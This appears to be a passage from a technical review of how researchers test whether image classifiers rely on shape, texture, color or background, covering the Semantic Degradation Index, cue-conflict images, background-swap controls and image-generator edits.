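Jiang and colleagues' solution is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much a transformation blurs the boundaries between categories. They built their own set of 800 photographs in 16 categories by Burgert and colleagues' method, and computed the index in these steps:

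1. Shrink each image to 128 by 128 pixels and divide it into regions three times: as a whole, into four quarters, and into 16 squares. This gives 21 regions.
2. In each region and color channel, apply a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly brightness varies at different scales, directions and positions. Put the logarithms of all these measurements into one long list.
3. Rescale every measurement by its mean and standard deviation on the original images, then compress the list to at most 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
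4. Use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find the directions, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories of original images.
5. Put the altered images through the same steps without refitting anything, and measure how well the categories still separate.

For the last step, let z_i be the position of image i in the final space, μ_k the average position of category k, μ the average of all images, and n_k the number of images in category k. Then:

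S_B = sum over categories of n_k × ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = sum over all images of ‖z_i − μ_k‖², where k is the category of image i

J = S_B / (S_W + ε)

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

S_B measures how far apart the categories are, and S_W measures how spread out the images are within each category. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If J is 4 for the original photographs and 1 for blurred copies, the SDI is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated in the altered images as in the originals.

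Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur and grid distortion at many strengths, calculated the SDI for each, and plotted it against the share of accuracy each network kept. Where the SDI ranges for blur and distortion overlapped, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur. They conclude that, for these transformations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

### Two changes at once

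Jiang and colleagues matched the damage, but they also replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion, a smooth warp. Either change could have reversed the result, and their figures suggest that the warp contributed substantially. Before the matched comparison, they tested each network at a single setting per transformation, chosen to represent its typical effect. The table shows the share of accuracy each CNN kept.

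| CNN | Blur | Grid distortion | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |

Four of the five already lost more under blur, without any matching. In sharp contrast, Burgert and colleagues' basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle. Changing the transformation may therefore have been enough to reverse the order, and the SDI may have added little. The blur also differs from Burgert and colleagues' main texture test, which used a bilateral filter that removes less texture.

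A researcher could separate the two changes by calculating the SDI for patch shuffling and bilateral filtering and comparing accuracy at equal SDI values. If the networks then lost more accuracy from filtering than from shuffling, the reversal would be due to the matching.

The warp may also be a weak test of shape. Animals bend, and people photograph objects from many angles, so even a network that relies on shape may have learned to tolerate moderate warping and may lose little accuracy on warped images.

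### Problems with the index

The SDI can exaggerate how well the original categories separate, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the space and measured J_original on the same 800 images. With 512 numbers per image and only 50 images per category, LDA can find directions that separate the categories by coincidence. Suppose the 512 numbers were pure random noise, unrelated to the categories. With the usual scaling of the LDA directions, the expected value of J on the images used for fitting would be:

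J = 512 / (800 − 16 − 512 − 1) = 1.9

On new images of the same kind it would be about 15/784, or 0.02. So part of J_original is probably coincidence, and a transformation that disturbs this coincidence raises the SDI even if it removes no real information about the categories. Blur and warping may disturb it at different rates. Fitting the space on other ImageNet photographs would avoid this problem. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but those would have the same problem if they were computed in the same space.

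The wavelet measurements may also favor the conclusion that texture matters more. Shrinking the images to 128 pixels discards all detail above 64 cycles per image, while the CNNs received images that can hold up to 112. A mild blur does the most damage in this range, so the SDI would understate it. Warping moves edges, and because the index records each measurement at a fixed position, it may overstate the damage to a warped object that is still easy to recognize. Jiang and colleagues raised a similar objection to Burgert and colleagues' shape scores, using the example of a photograph moved five pixels sideways. Computing the SDI of that shifted photograph would be a good check. If the index has both biases, a blur is more damaging than a warp with the same SDI, and CNNs would probably do worse on the blurred images whichever property they relied on.

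Even a perfect measure of lost information would not show whether the altered images were unfamiliar to the network. If a transformation shifts every image by the same amount in the final space, the category averages and the overall average move together, and S_B and S_W stay the same. If it halves all distances, both fall to a quarter. Either way, J barely changes and the SDI stays close to 0, although a frozen network could fail completely on such images. Model B's failure on gray fruit is an example, since every input received the same push toward "apple".

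Much of a CNN's accuracy loss under blur may come from shifted internal statistics, since Mummadi and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy that a ResNet-18 lost to blur by refitting only its normalization scales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the transformations, models, dataset and features they chose, and that the SDI doesn't make the transformations identical.

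They also tested whether altered images change the features that predict brain activity. They fitted linear models to predict the fMRI responses of eight people from a network's features on ordinary photographs, then gave those models features from altered copies. The predictions worsened less for transformers than for CNNs. But the linear models were also frozen, and the measured responses were to the original photographs. The result shows that transformer features change less in ways that affect the linear models' predictions, but it can't distinguish reliance on a feature from fragility to unfamiliar input.

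### A retrained model as the yardstick

Retraining would measure the damage more directly. For each strength of blur and warp, a researcher would train a new ResNet-50 on the altered photographs and test it on new ones with the same alteration. The researcher would then compare the frozen model's accuracy on blurred and warped photographs at strengths where the retrained models are equally accurate. In this invented example, the frozen model scores 75% on ordinary photographs.

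| | Retrained model | Frozen model | Information gap | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 65% | 30% | 10 | 35 |
| Warp | 65% | 45% | 10 | 20 |

The two transformations have the same information gap, so unequal damage no longer explains why the frozen model does worse under blur. The 15-point difference in the adaptation gap could still come from reliance on texture or from greater sensitivity to blur. The yardstick solves the problem that Jiang and colleagues identified, but addressing unfamiliarity would still require comparison images or re-estimated statistics.

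Unlike the SDI, this measure uses new test images, keeps the full resolution and doesn't depend on hand-designed features, but it takes more computing time. Burgert and colleagues needed about 10 days on one graphics processor to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so training one model for each of five strengths of two transformations would take about 100 days, or 17 days on their six-processor server.

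Existing results don't settle what such a network would score on shuffled images. Brendel and Bethge found that a BagNet with 33-pixel windows had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The squares of a 6-by-6 shuffle are slightly larger than those windows, which suggests that a lot of information survives shuffling, but most of a BagNet's windows would cross a border between squares. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a CNN trained on 32-pixel images lost considerable accuracy when the researchers cut the images into a 4-by-4 grid and rearranged the squares.

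Researchers can also avoid seams by scrambling a network's internal features instead of the pixels. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes networks with a base that detects local features and later layers that combine them across the image. Randomly moving the features during testing lowered accuracy only slightly on a set of animal photographs but severely on sketches. The effect differed substantially between the animal photographs and ImageNet, although both contain natural images. How much a CNN depends on spatial arrangement therefore varies with the dataset, which makes it less likely that a single ranking of shape and texture holds for all CNNs.

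### Findings the two studies share

Both groups found that removing color reduced the accuracy of ImageNet models the least. This is probably the safest result in either study, because any difficulty with gray images would have made the drop larger. Since the drop was small, the models can rely only a little on color, at least on average and for these broad categories.

Both studies also found large differences between models with the same general task. Burgert and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s with the same architecture, and one kept 27.6% of its accuracy on shuffled images while the other kept 61.8%. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under blur and severe warping. Training may explain some of that too. Of Jiang and colleagues' ten models, the transformer DeiT3 kept the most accuracy under blur (93.5%) and in grayscale (99.1%), and its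 standard training recipe includes both blurred and gray photographs.

Burgert and colleagues show that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 fails on finely shuffled photographs and copes better with smoothed ones. Jiang and colleagues show that this order can reverse when shape is disrupted in a different way. Both results can be true of the same network because each describes its response to particular altered images, and neither study establishes whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture.

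### Replies since July 2026

The most direct reply to Burgert and colleagues was Kayyam's *CNNs Don't See Shape*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Kayyam argues that their transformations leave traces of the removed property, and that CNNs are texture-biased because of their architecture. Kayyam adds in the abstract that other researchers have confused sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. That distinction matters for the phrase "local shape", since a 6-by-6 shuffle breaks up contours as well as the arrangement of parts.

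Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 28-pixel images of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to give the right answer. He then tested them on images with the pairing reversed, with texture alone, and with shape alone. The networks followed texture when the two properties conflicted and did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two kinds of test agreed.

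But a plain shape without texture was also new to these networks, so the last comparison could reflect either reliance on texture or unfamiliar input. It may also be easier to learn to tell stripes from dots than small circles from small squares. Networks without convolutional filters, including a transformer, showed the same advantage for texture, which weakens the claim that convolution causes it.

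*The Shape of Events* (September 2026) offers some support for patch shuffling as a test of shape. The researchers trained a photograph classifier partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so emphasizes edges. This classifier chose shape over texture more often when the two conflicted, and its accuracy fell more sharply than an ordinary network's as the shuffled grid became finer. The researchers cite Burgert and colleagues for the difference between preferring a property and relying on it, and describe their own result as a shift in preference.

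Other recent papers still treat texture bias as established. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, calls it an inherent weakness of CNNs and proposes a training penalty that lowered a ResNet-50's measured texture bias from 55.11% to 29.73%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) makes the same assumption and tests whether language guidance reduces texture reliance, using stylized and conflicting images. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the experiments by Burgert and colleagues or by Jiang and colleagues.

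## Tests that change a property while keeping images natural

In the dispute over shape and texture, both groups removed a property and counted how many answers became wrong. Researchers can instead replace the property with another natural value, such as elephant skin on a cat, and check whether the network's answer changes to match. Wrong answers are then more informative, because a network that fails only because an image is unfamiliar could give almost any answer, as ResNet-50 did when it classified a partly blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle. If the network answers "elephant" for the altered cat, it has almost certainly responded to the skin.

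### Cats with elephant skin

The networks' failures on silhouettes and line drawings could have come from unfamiliar input, so Geirhos and colleagues designed cue-conflict images to have fairly natural statistics while combining the shape of one class with the texture of another. They began with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, spread evenly over 16 categories, and kept only photographs that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm then redrew objects with the textures from other photographs. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture categories matched.

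Ten people and the four CNNs sorted the images into the 16 categories. The instructions told people to click on the category they saw and explained that there was no right answer. The table and the shape-bias score both leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
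| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

General confusion would not explain why ResNet-50 named the texture's category more than three times as often as the shape's. But the result could depend on how the style-transfer algorithm mixed shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested object silhouettes filled with textures, made without that algorithm. People still mostly chose the shape, and the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in them.

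### Preference under disagreement

A cue-conflict test measures which of two properties a network follows when they indicate different classes. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always indicate the same class, so the network may be able to classify those photographs without the property it follows in the test.

Suppose two networks classify images by adding up points for each class. Model F gives a class 6 points for a matching texture and 5 for a matching shape, while Model G gives 10 for texture and 1 for shape. In a cue-conflict test, both classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so both have a shape bias of zero. Now suppose a researcher removes the cat's texture, and random details in the image give some other class 3 points. Model F still classifies the image as a cat, by 5 points to 3, but Model G gets it wrong. The two models have the same shape bias even though only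 Model G needs texture to recognize the cat.

This is why a ResNet-50 can follow texture in 77.9% of its decisions on images whose shape and texture conflict, yet keep most of its accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' test when a filter smooths texture away. Conversely, a network could follow shape in every conflict and still fail without texture if it needs both cues to classify confidently.

The definition of reliance also refers to a property's natural range. Cats' coats vary from black to tabby, but no cat has elephant skin. Swapping the coats of two cats would stay within that range but would rarely change the correct answer or the network's answer, so it would reveal little about how the network separates cats from elephants.

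### Were the images familiar after all?

Kim and colleagues doubt that cue conflict avoided the problem of unfamiliar images. They tested ImageNet-trained CNNs on the original cue-conflict images and counted how often the top prediction was the shape's class or the texture's class, once with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available and once with only a preselected group of labels, as in the usual scoring. They also built a new image set, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image shows one property. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object.

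| | Original images: shape | Original images: texture | New images: shape | New images: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, all labels | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |
| CNNs, preselected labels | 20% | 30% | | |
| People | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |

When all labels were available, about three quarters of the networks' answers on the original images named neither the shape class nor the texture class, so the published preference for texture describes a minority of their unrestricted answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a cat-shaped image, removing "rabbit" from the list changes a wrong answer into a shape answer. Shortening the list multiplied the shape score by five but the texture score by less than one and a half, so the choice of labels can change the measured preference as well as the accuracy.

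Scores are higher on the new images than on the original ones partly because of how the images were designed. On a cue-conflict image, a network's first choice can name only one of the two classes, so the shape and texture scores can't add up to more than 100%, whereas each score can reach 100% on the new images. Kim and colleagues also chose 20 new categories, ten with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, so that people and CNNs would recognize them. The higher scores are good evidence that the new images are clearer, but weaker evidence that white contours on black look familiar to a CNN. More than half of the networks' answers on those contours were still wrong.

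People's 95.9% shape preference may come partly from textures they could not identify. Participants correctly named the texture in the original images only 42% of the time, and they often disagreed with one another. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to ignore the shapes and report the texture, the answers still leaned substantially toward shape.

The transferred textures also contain some shape, so an answer that counts as a texture choice may partly be a response to small contours. As evidence for this, Kim and colleagues found that, across classes, networks' accuracy on the transferred textures correlated somewhat with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings.

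### What the ratio hides

Because shape bias is a ratio, it does not reflect how often the network recognized either property. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8. The score can also rise because the network gets worse at recognizing texture, even if it gets no better at recognizing shape.

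They found an example of this in networks whose numbers they stored at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, ImageNet accuracy fell, while shape bias on the original images rose. Someone who relied on the ratio would conclude that the damaged networks had learned to use shape.

Their alternative measures each property separately. For every image, they find the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all the labels, and average the reciprocals:

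shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the shape's class)

Shape sensitivity counts a first place as 1, a second place as 0.5 and a hundredth place as 0.01, and texture sensitivity is defined in the same way. Both sensitivities fell in the reduced-precision networks, as one would expect of damaged networks. On the new images, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet split almost evenly between shape and texture, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

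Kim and colleagues support their benchmark by testing 32 versions of ResNet-50 and checking whether the results match the expected effect of each training method. One group was trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool the models (adversarial training). This group showed a significant shift toward shape on the original images but none on the new ones. The researchers count this in favor of the new benchmark, because adversarial training isn't meant to teach shape. But training can have unintended effects, so this check assumes part of what it is supposed to establish.

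The background also affects the shape-bias score, because style transfer applies the new texture to the whole picture, including the white area around the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background but kept it on the object, and the same networks scored higher on shape bias. The increase was as large as the one that networks gained on the standard images from training on stylized photographs. A rise in shape bias after such training could therefore mean that the network has learned to discount a texture spread across the image, rather than learned more about shape.

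### Swapping backgrounds in pairs

A paired design deals with editing artifacts more directly. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used one to measure how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in the other it came from a randomly chosen class.

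Pasting leaves rough edges around the object and sometimes a fringe of the old background. Both sets contain these flaws, so they should lower accuracy about equally in both. Subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves the effect of a background that no longer fits the class:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

The same-class set thus serves as a comparison alteration, but its artifacts match those of the test images because the same procedure produced both.

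The table shows the results for two ResNet-50s. One learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other learned only the nine broad classes.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Total drop | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 |

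Both networks lost about 20 points, so without the same-class set they would look equally dependent on backgrounds. But the ImageNet network lost 13.9 points to the pasting procedure alone, while the other lost 6.4, so the gap is more than twice as large for the network trained on nine classes.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the networks on backgrounds alone, covering the object with a repeated strip of its surroundings. The nine-class network scored 43.6% and the ImageNet network 17.8%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Evidently, a misleading background could lower the nine-class network's accuracy much more. The researchers tried to explain the difference by the number of classes and the amount of training data, but neither accounted for much of it.

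They also trained a network on objects with random-class backgrounds, so the backgrounds did not help it predict the object's class. Its accuracies on the two pasted sets were nearly identical. This is a useful check on the method, because a gap caused by a hidden flaw in the random-class images would probably have remained.

Pasting the objects onto plain black would have been a worse test, because the removed area can reveal the class, as in the retraining experiments. A network trained on objects against black scored about 23% on pictures with only a background, apparently because the covered area revealed the object's size.

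### Swapping colors

The same pairing would work for color. A researcher would convert each photograph to a format that stores brightness separately from color, outline the object, and give it the average color and color variation of a donor object in another photograph. In one set, the donor would come from the same class, so a strawberry would take its color from another strawberry. In the other set, it would come from a random class, so a strawberry might take its color from a lime.

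If a network loses accuracy on recolored images only because they are unfamiliar, it should lose about the same amount on both sets. If it uses color to recognize strawberries, it should lose more on the random-class set. In the fruit example, the gap between the two losses would be 40 points for Model A, which classifies by color, and zero for Model B. The gap would also be small for cars, since a car given the color of another car or of a strawberry still has a plausible color.

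Most published color tests lack the same-class set. Singh and colleagues compared original colors, gray and false colors, following psychology experiments in which people name objects fastest in their usual colors, more slowly in gray and slowest in wrong colors. Their networks' accuracy followed the same order. They argue that incorrect color information causes the further drop from gray to false colors. But by their own divergence measure, images with switched color channels were less familiar than gray copies (0.1 compared with 0.06 on STL-10).

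Switching the channels also recolors the entire scene. A red flower turns blue, which is a normal color for a flower, but its green leaves turn red, so a network could fail because of either the flower or the leaves. *The Shape of Events* tests nine models on ImageNet photographs whose hues are rotated around the color wheel in steps of 36 degrees. This test has the same limitation because the rotation applies to every pixel.

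Recoloring only the object avoids this problem. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes 575 pairs of images for testing whether vision-language models report the color shown in an image or the object's usual color. The researchers took objects on white backgrounds, found each object's outline with a segmentation model, and changed only the hue, keeping saturation and brightness. Changing the hue has little effect on gray and black objects, so the researchers wrote separate rules for these.

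"Brightness" in this format means the largest of the three color values, which is different from luminance. Turning pure yellow (255, 255, 0) into pure blue (0, 0, 255) keeps this brightness at 255, but luminance falls from about 237 to 18 by the scikit-image formula. A banana recolored this way is darker as well as blue, and a network that uses light and dark could respond to the darkening. Keeping luminance constant would limit how vivid the new color could be, because no blue on a normal screen is as light as pure yellow.

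### Editing with image generators

Generative models can now edit images from written instructions, such as "change the color of the horse from brown to green", and can make changes that cutting and recoloring can't. Several recent projects use these models to change one property of a photograph. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent tests a classifier by itself. It can measure the classifier's confidence on real images, have an editing model change one attribute of an image, and measure how the confidence changes.

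Instructing an image generator to change one thing often changes others, because the generator has learned which things occur together. Turning a polar bear brown, for example, may also replace the snow. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned methods for filling in backgrounds because such a model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) reports that changing an object's color slightly alters the details around it. The paper uses a mask of the object to guide the edit, because models that label every pixel are sensitive to small changes anywhere in an image.

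Many projects have people check the edited images. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), researchers edited the sex-related features of faces. Five annotators helped filter the pairs by judging whether those features had changed correctly and whether the others had stayed the same, and the researchers kept 720 pairs from one collection and 632 from another. In *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026), which places people in settings that suggest a religion, nationality or economic status, reviewers still found problems after automatic filtering. The setting was unclear in 4.3% of the edited images and the wrong way round in 1.7%, and the person was missing in 0.3%.

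Some properties are much easier to edit than others. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) accepted 120 of 135 images with an animal in a new color (88.9%) and 120 of 133 with a traffic sign in a new shape (90.2%), but only 110 of 302 in which the number of objects had changed (36.4%). Discarding failed edits makes the remaining images cleaner, but it can bias the sample, since objects that are easy to edit may also be easy to recognize.

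People can't find every flaw, because networks respond to traces that people don't notice, such as those that identify a camera. The same researchers therefore passed the unedited examples through the image generator too, without changing their labels, so that both groups of images contain whatever traces it leaves. Like the same-class backgrounds, this exposes the network to the editing procedure without the change under test.

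Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use automatic checks. Their generator changes one attribute of an X-ray, such as the patient's apparent sex or the direction from which the machine took the picture. They check it in these ways:

- Null edit: they ask for the value the X-ray already has and measure how much the image changes.
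- Reversal: they change an attribute, change it back, and compare the result with the original.
- Attribute classifiers: separate networks judge whether the target attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same.

After edits to the viewing direction, the classifiers detected the intended direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original status for fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. The three other generators in the comparison scored between 70.6% and 76.2% on the fluid check, so some of the mismatches may be classifier errors, but the edit may also have altered signs of the fluid.

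A classifier used to judge edits can make the same mistakes as the classifier under test. If both detect fluid from an unrelated shadow, an edit that keeps the shadow and removes the fluid will pass. The null edit doesn't have this weakness, and it could also serve as a baseline for the model under test. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can't restore detail that its compression step discards. Any accuracy a classifier loses on null-edited X-rays is unrelated to the attribute. Subtracting that loss would give a better estimate of the attribute's effect, again assuming that the two losses add up.

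Comparing two models on the same edited images can rule out lost information as the cause of an accuracy drop. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests a classifier built from an image generator. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.43% on the original images to 76.76% with an altered background color and 72.38% with an altered background texture. A version of OpenCLIP scored 92.00% and 90.10% on the same altered images, so the objects were still recognizable. The researchers conclude that the diffusion classifier relies far more on context.

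The diffusion classifier may still be more fragile and do worse on any unusual image. It scored only 81.30% on images without a background, while OpenCLIP scored 97.14%. But it scored 96.95% in a condition called "class name", which apparently means a background generated from the name of the object's class. If so, replacing the background doesn't generally lower this classifier's accuracy, and the case for feature reliance is stronger.

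### Combinations that rarely occur

Even a flawless swap can produce a rare or impossible scene, such as a fish on a motorway. The same-class comparison controls for the effect of pasting but not for the strangeness of the combination, because only the random-class set contains fish on motorways. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, and ranked the pairings by how different the object's class was from the background's original class. They measured this difference using the final layers of ten trained classifiers, which represent similar classes by similar lists of numbers.

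They then tested 35 models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance and was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most different pairings than for the most similar ones. Like Xiao and colleagues, they compared pasted images only with other pasted images, because scaling and inserting an object lowers accuracy by itself. The decline remained when they accounted for the object's position and size and, in a separate sample of 30,000 images, for visible edges around it.

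A steady decline fits both reliance on context, since a more distant background gives more misleading evidence, and growing unfamiliarity. On a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms and other human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy rose with distance. This favors reliance on context if distance measures how rare a pairing is, because unfamiliarity alone would not then predict a rise. But distance may not measure rarity, since dogs and sofas are very different classes, yet dogs often lie on sofas. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by word meaning instead, the curves had a different form. Counting how often objects and scenes occur together in the training photographs would measure rarity better.

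They also looked inside one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some of its errors, many image patches still indicated the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. Using this evidence to rerank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the procedure. In those errors, the network had processed the object well enough to recognize it, so neither lost information nor a general failure on unfamiliar input explains them very well.

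Plausible swaps are hardest to make when two properties almost always occur together, which is also when researchers most need them. The color swap in the fruit example was fair because color and shape disagreed in 18% of the photographs. If 99% of apples were red and 99% were round, with matching figures for pears, color and shape would disagree in only 2%. A network could then have seen too few green round apples in training for its answers on them to show how it handles ordinary fruit.
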